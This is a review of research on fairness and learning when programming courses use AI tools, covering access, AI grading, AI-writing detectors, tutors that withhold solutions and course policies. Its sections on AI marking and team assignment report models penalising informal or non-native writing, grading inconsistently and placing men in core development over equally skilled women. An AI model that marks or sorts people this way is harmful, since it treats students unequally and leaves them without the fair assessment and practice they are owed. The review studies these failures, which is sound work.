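Even if an AI tool answers every student equally well, the course around it can still be unfair. A student may be unable to afford the tool, learn less from it than a classmate, or face a false accusation of having used it. People who call a course fair or unfair may have any of three standards in mind:

- The same access: every student can use equally good tools.
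- The same treatment: tools, markers and rules do not distinguish between students for reasons irrelevant to the work.
- The same chance to learn: students who make a similar effort can make similar progress, whatever experience or money they started with.

### One class judged by three standards

Suppose half of the students in a programming class have programmed before. Coursework and a supervised exam without AI each count for half of the final mark. In the first year, only a few students pay for a chat assistant. In the second year, the university gives the same assistant to everyone in a similar class.

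| Average mark | First year, experienced | First year, beginners | Second year, experienced | Second year, beginners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework | 85 | 65 | 90 | 88 |
| Exam | 75 | 55 | 75 | 55 |
| Final mark | 80 | 60 | 82.5 | 71.5 |

Access is now equal, and the gap in final marks has shrunk from 20 points to 11. But without help, the beginners program no better than the previous year's beginners did. The lecturer can no longer tell from their coursework marks when they are struggling.

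The 20-point exam gap does not by itself show an unequal chance to learn, because the experienced students started ahead. The lecturer would also need to test students at the start of the course to compare how much each group improved.

Meeting one standard can also break another. If the lecturer offers extra tutorials only to beginners, the beginners may catch up, but the two groups no longer get the same treatment. If only the exam counts, the assistant can't inflate anyone's mark, but the gap in final marks returns to 20 points.

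*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar split between coursework and exams in a course on mathematical proofs, where 75 randomly chosen students got access to an AI support system earlier than 78 others. Before the others got access, the early group scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the next midterm, which everyone took without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the other group 71.5, a difference that chance could explain. These group averages do not show whether weaker students' homework improved most.

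Evidence that AI narrows gaps in assisted work comes from outside education. According to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an AI assistant improved less educated people's work by almost 0.4 standard deviations more than it improved more educated people's work. The experiment did not test how well participants could work afterwards without the assistant.

### When every student has the same tool

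Price is the most obvious barrier to equal access, although student offers partly remove it. If a course lets students choose any tool, those who can pay for a stronger model or a larger allowance may still have an advantage. In a first course this advantage is probably small, because even older models can solve most simple exercises. It matters more in a term project, where a student might use up a free allowance long before finishing the program.

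Mak, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI*, warn that differences in universities' policies and funding may create unequal access. Their review found that researchers in the United States dominate the research on AI in computing education, so problems in less wealthy countries may be underreported.

*Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports on a first programming course at a large American university that came close to equal access. The teachers built the course around Copilot, partly because students could get it free, but login problems forced them to drop it from some exams where they had planned to allow it.

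The researchers compared the marks of the 207 students who supplied background information. Each figure below is the difference in points between students with and without a characteristic, after adjusting for the other characteristics. Students could not use Copilot on most of the exam questions, but they could use it on the projects.

| Characteristic | Exams | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Black, Latino, Native American or Pacific Islander | −8.4 | −2.5 |
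| Programmed before | +3.2 | +0.6 |
| Female or non-binary | −1.9 | −0.5 |
| Low income | −1.9 | +1.6 |

Only the exam gaps by ethnic group and earlier programming experience were statistically significant. Vadaparty and colleagues conclude that projects reduce long-standing gaps between groups, but the gaps may have been smaller on projects only because high marks were easy to get. They note that most project marks were near the maximum, which leaves little room for any group to fall behind. The data are also compatible with an ethnic gap on projects of up to 7.9 points, almost as large as the exam gap.

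There was also no comparison class without Copilot, and similar gaps existed in programming courses long before AI, so the exam results do not show that Copilot caused or worsened them. The gaps persisted despite free access to Copilot.

The small gaps by gender and income are in marks, and it is less clear whether these groups use the tools differently. Use does seem to vary with grades and confidence. In a study by Margulieux and colleagues, students who used AI more had lower grades, less confidence in their abilities and more fear of failure. They may have turned to AI because they were struggling. If so, equal access gives help to those who need it most, though it is unclear whether they learn from it.

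### Twenty-one students and a widening gap

*The Widening Gap* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known source for the claim that AI helps strong students and misleads struggling ones. The researchers observed 21 of the 27 students in a first C++ course at a small American university. The teacher had encouraged the class to use Copilot and ChatGPT from the start and often discussed their mistakes.

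Each student had 35 minutes to write a program that reads a series of numbers and reports whether more of them are positive or negative. Students could use both tools, and they spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked. An eye tracker followed their gaze, so the researchers could tell, for example, how long someone looked at a suggestion.

Twenty of the 21 students finished, but ten had trouble managing their problem solving, for instance because they started coding before they understood the task. These ten took 22.7 minutes on average, compared with 12.0 for the other eleven. The faster students generally knew what they wanted to write, used Copilot to write it faster and ignored suggestions that didn't fit.

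One struggling student misread the task and began counting even and odd numbers. Copilot then supplied most of a program for the wrong problem. The student reread the instructions at least five times and asked ChatGPT for help before noticing the mistake, then solved the right problem within three minutes. Another student asked ChatGPT for instructions without the full answer, but the reply included the code. The student copied it and later asked the researcher how a loop stops, but the student's final program passed every test.

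Struggling students also accepted more of Copilot's suggestions, though the difference is smaller than reported. The reported average acceptance rates are 34.1% for students with difficulties and 24.5% for those without. These averages match the individual results only if the one student who failed to finish, who had five kinds of difficulty, is counted as having had none. Counting that student among those with difficulties changes the averages to 32.5% and 25.1%.

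The experiment found a gap between students who all had AI, but it cannot show that AI widened the gap, because nobody did the task without AI. An earlier study of 31 students without AI had already found five of the eight kinds of difficulty. The three new ones were suggestions that interrupted students' thinking, suggestions that misled them, and false confidence that hid how far behind they were. The tools helped nearly everyone finish, so they may have narrowed the gap in finished work. The researchers gave no later test, so the gap in what students learned is unknown.

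### Later evidence on who benefits

Kazemitabaar and colleagues' experiment included a group without AI, but it gave only a hint that Codex widened the gap between stronger and weaker children. Codex's apparent benefit was concentrated among the stronger children and was not statistically significant.

Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, looked for such a pattern among university students. Of their 318 participants, 81 studied Python and the rest studied game theory. The Python students had programmed before but were new to the language. The researchers randomly gave two thirds of each group access to GPT-4o while they studied, did an assignment and reviewed the material. Everyone then took an exam without GPT-4o.

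In Python, students with more prior knowledge appeared to benefit more from access to GPT-4o. The benefit rose by about one exam point with each step from low to middle to high prior knowledge, and by a similar amount with each step in university ranking. In game theory, the differences were close to zero. None of these results was statistically significant, and the Python comparison group had only 27 students. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the evidence when it says that stronger students tended to benefit more.

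Of the 54 Python students with access to the tool, 28 mostly copied its answers, five did the assignment without it, and 21 tried the problems first or checked the answers. Those 21 tended to have more prior knowledge. Accounting for these habits reduced the link between prior knowledge and exam scores by about a third. But students chose their own habits, so teaching everyone to try problems first or check answers would not necessarily close the gap in scores.

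A single session may also be too short to show what lower achievers gain. *Who Benefits, and When?* (2026) followed students who learned with AI over a semester. High achievers improved early and lower achievers later, but the effects had weakened by the end. An experiment that stopped halfway would have shown a widening gap and missed the lower achievers' later gains.

Two small studies of programming students found different results on how much beginners leave to the tool. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities*, gave 24 undergraduates programming tasks with ChatGPT. It improved beginners' results most, but they often learned nothing from the tasks. More experienced students used it more selectively. Adeeb and Muldner had 21 novices work out what code does, with ChatGPT available. According to the abstract reprinted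 by The Third Bit (2026), the novices solved far more on their own than the researchers had expected. The difference may be due to the tasks, since students have less reason to request a finished program when they are asked what existing code does.

Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that less experienced working programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced ones became more productive. These figures describe output at work, so they are weak evidence about who learns more in a course.

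### When AI gives the marks

Marks can be unequal even when no AI tool does the marking. *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026) found that course averages at one university were 0.24 grade points higher where teachers had not adapted their courses to AI, compared with a step of 0.30 from C to C+. A student's grade may now depend partly on whether the teacher has made AI less useful for coursework, but only a few teachers had made no changes, and they may have been more generous markers anyway.

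If teachers use an AI model to mark students' work, it may also reward writing style instead of content. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* tested this with 60 questions, 20 each in programming, mathematics and essay writing. The researchers wrote a good answer to each question, then made three versions with the same content, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one in typical non-native phrasing. This gave them 180 altered answers. Two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were told to ignore style and marked every version out of 10.

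| Change to an essay | Points lost, Llama | Points lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six of these penalties were statistically significant, but none of the programming penalties was, probably because a model can check whether code is correct regardless of the English around it. But many programming courses also include marked project reports and written reflections, which are closer to essays.

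The programming test used only 20 answers for each type of change, so it could have missed a small penalty. It also did not show whether style affects the marks of students who are close to failing, because all the original answers were fairly good. Marks can be inaccurate without being biased. In mathematics, the models gave nearly everyone high marks, which had almost no relationship to the human marks. In programming, the models' marks agreed moderately with human marks (correlation about 0.48).

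AI marking can treat students unequally even when neither their style nor their identity affects the marks. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had two models mark 180 real reports on research papers that students wrote for a graduate software engineering course. The two models ranked the students quite differently, and neither model's marks closely matched its own earlier ones.

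Zhou and colleagues also had one of the models, Grok, mark 50 reports in a single conversation, with its earlier marks visible. These marks differed significantly from the ones it gave when marking each report separately. The ranking also changed with the order of the reports, so if files were marked alphabetically, a student's rank could depend on their file name. Starting a new conversation for each report avoids this problem but doesn't make the marks reliable. Of the 29 reports that human markers had graded B or lower, the models put only 24% to 31% in their bottom fifth, compared with the 20% expected from random ranking.

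### Detectors and false accusations

A course that restricts AI has to enforce the rule, and poor enforcement can hurt honest students. Some detectors of AI-written prose have low error rates. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, rarely flagged essays from before ChatGPT. Code is harder to judge, because short programs that solve the same exercise look much alike whoever writes them. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a test of eight detectors in which accuracy dropped sharply for code and for text in languages other than English.

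Newer detectors trained on code do better. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, compared their detector with 12 other methods, each at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written files. Their best version caught 48.4% of files containing AI code, and the best of the others caught 36.1%. Six statistical methods that need no special training caught less than 1%, which is no better than flagging files at random. The new detector did much worse when AI had written only part of a file. When the researchers left comments out of the analysis, an earlier version's detection rate fell from 47.1% to 21.4%, so a student could probably avoid detection fairly often by deleting comments.

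The detector's false-alarm rate was below 1% on 19,445 files from before 2022, but the rate for the worst-affected programming language was about ten times the overall rate. The false-alarm rate for individual lines was 17%, so a teacher who shows a student the highlighted lines as proof would be using the least reliable part of the result. The files came from public software projects, and error rates on beginners' code may differ.

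Small error rates also add up over a term. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest work, a student who submits 13 assignments has about a 12% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. In practice, a student with an unusual style would probably get several false flags while most others got none, and repeated flags look more like proof of cheating.

*Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach at Purdue University. The tool looks for C features that the course has not taught, odd comments and sudden bursts of new code in the saved history of a student's work. It then ranks students by suspicion, and staff decide which cases to pursue. In spring 2026, staff flagged 267 of 584 students (45.7%).

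Among the 150 students with the highest scores, reviewers found too little evidence against four. Some of these four had pasted code from the assignment sheet, which looked like a burst, and others had used features not yet taught in a way that suggested earlier experience. These four cases do not establish a false-accusation rate, because nobody knows how many of the 267 flagged students had used AI. The reviewers gave students the benefit of the doubt, but the median review took only about a minute and a half.

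Flagged students averaged 61.9% on supervised exams, while the others averaged 73.5%. This gap supports the claim that many flagged students had not learned the material, but it can't confirm any individual accusation, because an honest student can also get poor exam marks. Students who learned C elsewhere or are repeating the course are also more likely to be suspected under this method, because they are more likely to know features that the course has not taught.

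Teachers without such software often rely on the same clue. An instructor at the University of Chicago told the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, that she had more suspicions than evidence. She was fairly sure a student had used an AI tool if their code went far beyond the course and they couldn't explain where they had learned it, but she found ordinary-looking code very hard to judge. She let students report themselves, and those who did lost a letter grade on each affected assignment. Under such a policy, a student who admits using AI can get a lower grade than one who used it just as much but submitted ordinary-looking code and said nothing.

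Students may also not know what the rule is. In *Beyond Perspectives* (Ren, McDowell and Zhou, 2026), a teacher describes students who used syntax the class had not been taught but denied using AI. The teacher then realizes that he or she had never told the class what was allowed. A student in the same discussion describes taking notes and practising after getting help from AI, but a teacher could not see the notes or practice in the submitted program.

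A false accusation can harm a student even if they are later cleared. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* summarizes news reports of students who had to prove their innocence while universities withheld their grades, putting some students' graduation at risk. *Navigating the Intersection of AI and Academic Integrity* (Creo, 2025) gives a data science student's own account of being accused over homework. These accounts show the harm an accusation can do, but not how often accusations are wrong.

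### Project teams chosen from names

In a group project, fairness also depends on who gets which role, because students practise the work their role requires. Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) tested what happens if a teacher asks an AI model to assign the roles, in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*. Bias in these assignments is a different risk from bias in the answers AI gives students, and students may never know that their teacher used AI.

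The researchers invented classes of 28 students with names typical of men or women in seven countries. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 to place each student in one of four teams: core development, interface design, databases or quality assurance. The models received names alone, names and years of study, or names and technical skills. The researchers varied which skills went with which names across versions of each class, so that a difference in where men and women were placed would not simply reflect their qualifications.

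With names alone, the bias was very strong. GPT-4.1's odds ratio was 0.12. If it were equally likely to assign a woman to interface design or core development, it would assign a man to interface design about 11% of the time and to core development about 89% of the time. The bias was even stronger in the other two models.

Information about skills reduced the bias but did not remove it. Each set of skills suited two teams, and the models chose one of the two in more than 99% of cases. When the two teams were core development and interface design, the models still favored men for core development. The table converts the odds ratios into probabilities, assuming that a woman with the same skills has a 50% chance of being chosen for core development.

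| Model | Odds ratio for men | Woman's chance | Man's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.81 | 50% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.53 | 50% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.43 | 50% | 59% |

For GPT-5.2, for example, if the woman's chance is 50%, her odds are 1 and the man's are 2.81, so his chance is 2.81 / (1 + 2.81), or about 74%. The gap in percentage points depends on the woman's chance. If hers were 80%, the man's would be 92%.

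A teacher would find this bias hard to notice because each placement looks reasonable for that student's skills. It appears only when someone compares many men and women with the same skills. The bias was also limited to certain choices; none of the models significantly favored either gender when choosing between databases and quality assurance, for example.

The effects of nationality were less consistent once the models had information about students' skills. Entezami and colleagues did not correct for their many comparisons, so some of these smaller effects may be due to chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the preference for men in core development, which appeared in all three models. The experiment does not show how often teachers assign teams this way, or whether they would accept the results.

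A teacher could remove the names before asking, but the models also tended to put final-year students in core development and first-years in interface design when given their years of study. The instructions were to place students where they would be most effective. That is a sensible goal for a company, but in a course it probably gives the most practice in core programming to the students who have already had the most.

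## Whether tools built for teaching do better

In randomised trials, tools that withhold solutions have sometimes prevented harm, but students who used them have not clearly learned more than students who practised without AI. In principle, these tools should teach better than general-purpose ones, because students sometimes learn only if they don't get the answer, and vendors build general-purpose tools to complete requests. That mismatch may explain many of the problems students have with general-purpose tools.

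The argument is right about how general-purpose tools behave by default, but most teaching tools run on the same language models. They differ from general-purpose tools mainly in the instructions and checks that developers add around the model. TutorRL is an exception because its developers trained the model itself to teach.

Withholding solutions may help students learn in some cases, but not in all. Students also learn from worked examples, which give them complete solutions. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, undergraduates learned more about an unfamiliar topic with an ordinary chatbot than without one. A novice who spends an hour looking for a missing bracket probably learns little from the search.

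Even where withholding the solution would help, students may not do the work a tool leaves to them. A student who gets a hint instead may think harder, but may also guess, give up or open ChatGPT in another window.

### How Iris turns a question into a hint

Bassner, Frankford and Krusche (2024), in *Iris*, describe a tutor they built into Artemis, a platform that distributes and automatically tests programming exercises. Suppose a student at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) has written the faulty averaging function and asks Iris why it crashes. In the 2024 version, GPT-3.5 Turbo handled the question in four steps:

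1. It rated the question's relevance from 1 to 10. If the rating was below 5, Iris asked the student to rephrase the question and stay on topic.
2. It chose which of the student's files to read, and could also read the record of the last attempt to build the program.
3. It wrote an answer using those files, the exercise text, the automatic test results and the conversation so far.
4. It compared the answer with the rules for tutors and rewrote it if it gave away too much.

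The rules describe an "excellent tutor" who replies with a single clue, counter-question or piece of general advice, and never with code or concrete steps. For the averaging function, a suitable reply might be "What is the value of `count` after the loop if nobody passed?" The student would still have to work out that it is 0, connect this with the division and move the check.

The fourth step was necessary because GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to give away solutions even when instructed not to. CodeHelp instead filters solution code out of its answers, while the CS50 Duck, a chatbot for a Harvard course, relies on instructions. Students using CodeHelp also have to supply their code themselves, whereas Iris gets it from Artemis.

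A tool can also change what it withholds as the course progresses. *Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?* (2026), a talk about a data science course, describes a tutor that follows the teaching calendar and withholds techniques the course has not introduced yet. Such a tutor could avoid suggesting `np.mean` in the week on loops and allow it later.

Bassner and colleagues surveyed 121 students who had each sent Iris at least ten messages. Almost all (92%) felt comfortable asking it questions without worrying about being judged, but only 44% agreed that it directly helped with their problems. Some (43%) said that exercises would be harder without it, so even a tool that withholds solutions can leave students feeling dependent on it. The survey did not measure what they learned.

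### Iris, ChatGPT and no AI in Munich

The Iris team later tested its tutor in a much larger trial, reported in TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026). The trial randomly assigned students in a first programming course to use Iris, ChatGPT, or only traditional web resources. Students had 90 minutes for an exercise in concurrent programming, where several parts of a program run at the same time. They had to divide the work of adding up numbers among these parts.

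TUM's *Study Results*, a page by the Iris team, gives these averages:

| Measure | Iris | ChatGPT | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analyzed | 91 | 88 | 96 |
| Exercise score | 57.5% | 71.8% | 29.9% |
| Frustration | 3.21 | 3.13 | 4.09 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 2.82 | 2.64 | 2.42 |

Both AI groups did far better on the exercise than the group without AI, with effect sizes of 0.76 for Iris and 1.10 for ChatGPT. But neither AI group learned more, as measured by a knowledge test at the start and end. All three groups improved, and their gains did not differ significantly. Contractor and Reyes put the AI groups' differences from the group without AI at −0.07 and −0.01 standard deviations. The groups also did not differ significantly in how well they understood code.

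With about 90 students per group, each of these estimates could easily be wrong by 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. The trial is therefore evidence against a loss of three quarters of a standard deviation, like those in the single-session experiments by Shen and Tamkin and by Bergh and Vassar, but it does not rule out a modest loss or gain.

A weakness of the trial is that the team's quality filters removed 177 of the original 452 students (39%). If the filters removed struggling students from one group and careless ones from another, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. The three groups ended up about the same size, which is mildly reassuring, but they could still differ in the kinds of students they contained.

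In the Iris trial, students who used Iris had significantly higher motivation, meaning interest in the task for its own sake, than students without AI (effect size 0.55), while students who used ChatGPT did not (0.32). The Iris team describes its tutor as the only tool that raised motivation, but the two AI groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.23), so the trial does not establish that Iris motivates students more than ChatGPT does.

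Students found ChatGPT easier to use and better at resolving problems with the exercise. The team calls this a "comfort trap", and TUM's summary adds that smoother progress hides "less learning". The knowledge test does not support that claim, because ChatGPT users did not score significantly lower than Iris users. Students may have rated ChatGPT higher simply because it helped them more with the exercise.

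ChatGPT did not finish every student's work. Its users' exercise scores averaged 72 out of 100, with a standard deviation of about 40 points, which is possible only if at least 18% of them scored below 50. Far fewer students would probably leave an exercise unfinished with a current coding agent, so the same trial might produce a different result today.

In an earlier trial, the team divided 33 students among the same three conditions and had them program the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a method of rearranging text. TUM (2025) reported an "encouraging uptick" in learning scores for Iris, but the differences in learning, time and accuracy were not statistically significant. The interviews were more informative, showing that students under time pressure put efficiency before learning, whichever tool they had.

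### Why unrestricted AI did harm in school mathematics

The best-known evidence for withholding answers comes from a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, a guided version or no AI. According to *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), the trial's main finding was that students with unrestricted AI did worse on later exams without it than students who had never used it.

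Students with ordinary GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, then scored 17% lower on the exam. These are relative differences, so if the group without AI had averaged 50 marks, the GPT-4 group would have averaged 41.5. The guided version gave teacher-designed hints instead of direct solutions. Its users solved 127% more practice problems than students without AI and scored about the same on the exam.

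The guided version therefore largely removed the harm, but students who solved more than twice as many problems with it still didn't do better on the exam. The trial also cannot show that withholding answers alone removed the harm, because the teachers' hints may have helped too. A general tutor such as Iris does not have teacher-prepared hints for each problem.

In both the Munich and Turkish trials, students with a teaching tool learned about as much as students without AI. Unrestricted AI clearly harmed learning only in the mathematics trial. Several differences between the trials could explain this.

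One possible explanation for the different results is how much the students without AI gained from practising. In Munich, those students scored only 30% on the exercise, so there may have been little successful practice for ChatGPT to replace. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, students without AI scored 69% for their code, and ChatGPT users later remembered significantly less than they did. If this explanation is right, unrestricted AI does most harm on exercises that students could have done alone, which include most of those in a first course.

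The tests also differed. The mathematics exam covered the topic that students had been practising, so skipping practice could directly lower their scores. The Munich students worked on one program but then answered questions about concepts and code. A student could become better at writing concurrent programs without scoring higher on such questions, or score well after reading an explanation from ChatGPT.

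The Munich trial may also have missed a modest loss, or the younger students in Turkey may have been more inclined to copy answers. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. A good start would be to repeat the Munich trial with an easier exercise, to see whether ChatGPT does harm when students can succeed without it.

### Explaining code before using it

A tool can also give students the whole answer but make them think about it before they use it. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tested this with 78 people (53 undergraduates and 25 recent graduates of a coding bootcamp). They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a library for building web pages.

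Participants were randomly assigned to three groups of 26 and had 90 minutes to build a website for choosing courses. One group worked by hand, one used unrestricted AI, and one used the same AI with an "explanation gate". Both AI groups used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Cursor editor.

When a participant tried to add AI-written code to the website, the gate opened a window where they had to explain why the code worked and how it handled changes to the page's data. GPT-4o scored the explanation from 1 to 5, and the code stayed locked until an explanation scored at least 3. Saying that a function sends a course's ID to the database and then changes the page earned a 2, because it did not connect the two events. Saying that `await` makes the page wait for the database's confirmation before it changes earned a 3. After a score below 3, the participant got guiding questions and tried again. Participants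 needed 2.4 attempts on average to pass.

After the building phase, Sankaranarayanan switched off the AI and damaged each participant's website by removing `await` and the code that undoes a failed enrollment. The page then showed a course as added even if the database had not saved it, and an unsaved course vanished when the page reloaded. Participants succeeded if they found and repaired the fault within 30 minutes.

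| Measure | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average website score | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Average building time | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| Repaired the fault | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

Mayr (2026) also reports these success rates in a survey of research in *Knowledge Markers*, but describes the gate as requiring students to explain their intentions. Students actually had to explain the AI's code, which is harder to do without reading it.

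The gap between 6 and 16 is probably too large to be due to chance, but the gate had given participants practice for part of the test. Its questions always covered changes to the page's data, and the fault was in how the website handled such a change. The passing explanation of `await` described the same keyword that Sankaranarayanan later removed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that explaining code helps people repair the same part of it soon afterwards, but weaker evidence that it makes them better at debugging other programs.

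People with the gate also spent 16 minutes longer building their websites, and Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the interruption itself may have helped. To separate the effect of the interruption from the effect of explaining the code, another group would have to wait or reread the code for the same time without explaining it.

The comparison with people who worked by hand is less reliable. They had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out, so they may have had a smaller program to search. The paper confirms that everyone in the two AI groups had a working enrollment system before the damage, but does not confirm this for the group that worked by hand.

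The six people who succeeded after using unrestricted AI had asked it for an average of 4.2 explanations, compared with 0.4 among the 20 who failed. The successful group chose to ask, so they may already have been better programmers. The gate imposed a similar habit on everyone in its group, and 72% of that group at first found it annoying or an obstacle.

Sankaranarayanan built the gate and was the study's only author, so an independent replication would be valuable, and the published software and test materials make one possible. For now, the result suggests that whether students see a solution matters less than whether they have to think about it before they go on.

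### Limits that did not improve results

In a trial by the developers of *AI Cosmos* (2026), a learning platform from Tsinghua University, withholding solutions did not help by itself. Students practised algorithms for programming contests in two sessions, then solved two new problems a week later. All three groups used the same language model:

| Tool | Full solutions | Students | Average score |
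|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Allowed | 17 | 61.5 |
| Chatbot told to act as a teacher | Withheld | 18 | 49.8 |
| *AI Cosmos*, with a place to run and debug code | Withheld | 19 | 68.0 |

The chatbot that acted as a teacher had the lowest average, but the overall differences were not statistically significant. On a stricter measure, students using *AI Cosmos* did significantly better than those using this chatbot, writing a substantially complete and correct version of the intended algorithm for an average of 1.11 problems out of two, compared with 0.50. Both tools withheld full solutions, so that cannot explain the gap. The developers credit the chance to run and repair code during the conversation.

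The researchers recruited 140 students but analyzed only the 54 who completed every session. Some of the others already knew the material, but dropout could also have distorted the results. Students could advance only after getting full marks on three practice problems, so those whose tool helped least may have been the most likely to drop out.

In *AI Literacy over Tool Design*, Azimi (2026) tested stricter limits in a seven-week data analysis course for master's students. Sixteen students had a Study Coach in their lab sessions, and 17 could use any AI tools they liked. The coach explained results and gave increasingly specific hints, but did not write code. Students had at most 25 hints and 15 minutes of AI use per session, and had to write a short reflection at the end.

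Azimi had expected the coach's users to learn more, but the two groups had similar assignment scores and made similar progress on a test of concepts. The study reports no statistical tests and was too small to detect a modest difference. The groups were also less separate than intended, because some of the coach's users, when stuck, looked at the screens of classmates with unrestricted tools, and students could use those tools at home.

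The hint limit also caused problems. Some students used most of their hints on the first difficulties and had few left for the harder tasks at the end, while others saved them and finished with most unused. Using hints well required the planning that the limit was supposed to teach. In both groups, students who had made their own rules, such as writing a solution first and using AI only to check it, got better scores, though they may have been stronger students to begin with.

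Making students wait for help can backfire too. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* reports an experiment in which students with continuous access to an AI tutor outperformed those with restricted access by 0.21 standard deviations. Students with restricted access sent bursts of requests as soon as they could use the tutor, while the others asked shorter questions more often, as difficulties arose. The experiment limited when students could use the tutor, so it is not evidence against a tutor that is always available but gives only hints.

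### Study modes and what students do after leaving them

Vendors have also added teaching features to their general-purpose tools, so students no longer need a separate product to get hints. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks questions and guides students through a problem in steps. Google followed with guided learning in Gemini, and Anthropic with learning modes for Claude. The learning mode in Claude Code leaves small pieces of a program for the user to write.

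The main weakness of these study modes is that they are optional. When OpenAI introduced study mode, students could turn it off during a conversation and ask for the solution. Even if a vendor removed the switch, students could paste the exercise into another tool. A teacher who recommends a study mode is therefore relying on students to choose the slower way when a deadline is near. None of the trials described here tested a vendor's study mode, so its effect on learning may be better or worse than that of Iris.

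Many students also make little use of the teaching tools available to them. In the three Munich courses where Bassner and colleagues introduced Iris, only 221 of 1,655 students (13%) sent it ten or more messages, although human tutors were also available. Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo, which guides students with questions, had major funding and Microsoft's support. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, spoke in 2024 of the biggest positive change education had ever seen. By April 2026, according to *Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?*, he had told the news outlet Chalkbeat that Khanmigo had been a "non-event" for many students.

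A teaching tool could still be worthwhile if it changed how students use ordinary chatbots afterwards. Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, looked for this effect in a graduate robotics course at EPFL. They built two tutors and randomly assigned each student to one for three programming sessions over six weeks. The Socratic tutor answered requests with questions about the student's reasoning. Before answering, the other tutor made students improve any request that was vague or only asked for a solution.

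In the first session, students with the Socratic tutor did worse on the programming tasks, but this difference later disappeared. The first two sessions showed no significant difference in learning. In the third, the 66 participants took a test before and after the exercise, and the Socratic group improved significantly more. Much of this was because the group started with lower scores. By the study's estimates, it was about half a standard deviation behind before the exercise and 0.2 standard deviations ahead after it. A group that happens to score low on one test will usually score closer to average on the next, so part of the improvement may be chance.

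For the next three weeks, students worked on a team project and could use the course chatbot without either tutor's restrictions. Of the 29 volunteers who had used the Socratic tutor, 13 mainly asked well-formed questions aimed at understanding, compared with 4 of the 23 who had used the other tutor. Teams with more such students did better in an oral exam on the theory than teams with more students who mainly asked for debugging help.

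This is the most encouraging result for study modes, because the habit appeared when students were free to ask for anything, but it is tentative. Only volunteers used the chatbot during the project, and the two groups did not differ in how they wrote requests while they still had their tutors. No group used an ordinary chatbot throughout, so it is unclear whether the Socratic tutor improved students' habits or the other tutor made them worse. Students also rated the Socratic tutor as less helpful for learning, so those most likely to benefit from a study mode may be quick to switch it off.

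## What teachers can change in the course

Teachers can't stop students from opening another AI tool at home, but they can decide when a course introduces AI, what counts towards the mark and which work students do under supervision. The three main policies are to keep AI out of the first courses, to use it from the first day, or to allow it for coursework and test students without it. No one appears to have compared all three in an experiment, so the case for each rests on arguments and on evidence from individual courses.

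### Keeping AI out of the first courses

The best argument for this policy is that beginners could do most first-course exercises themselves, so a tool that does the exercises for them takes away practice. They will also need that practice later to check AI-written code.

Computer science students at BYU-Idaho, a US university, write code without AI for their first two semesters. According to BYU-Idaho's *Why Computer Science Students Spend Two Semesters Learning to Code* (2026), teachers hand out printed code in class and students explain in pencil what it does. In later courses, teachers expect students to use AI and to finish projects in a few weeks that would otherwise take a semester.

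The department consulted employers ranging from Apple and Google to small start-ups, who said that AI magnifies a programmer's weaknesses as well as their skill. Employers know what they want from graduates, but they don't know whether two semesters without AI produce it better than one semester or none, and the university's account includes no exam results.

Valerie Barr, who teaches computer science at Bard College, argues more generally for caution. Bard College's *Valerie Barr Publishes an Op-Ed on AI in Communications of the ACM* (2025) summarizes her view that computing teachers have been too eager to adopt each new technology and should first ask what students need to learn. She wants a "balanced, modest, cautious" use of AI, which would allow a ban in first courses but doesn't require one.

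One instructor abandoned a plan to teach with Copilot after a short test in the middle of term. Lau, Boroojeni and colleagues (2026) interviewed him and 12 other people for *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design*. About 150 of his 450 students scored zero when they had to write a short Python function from scratch. The course's own chatbot avoided giving students code, but they could still have used other tools for homework. Without results from an earlier class, the test does not show that AI caused the zero scores.

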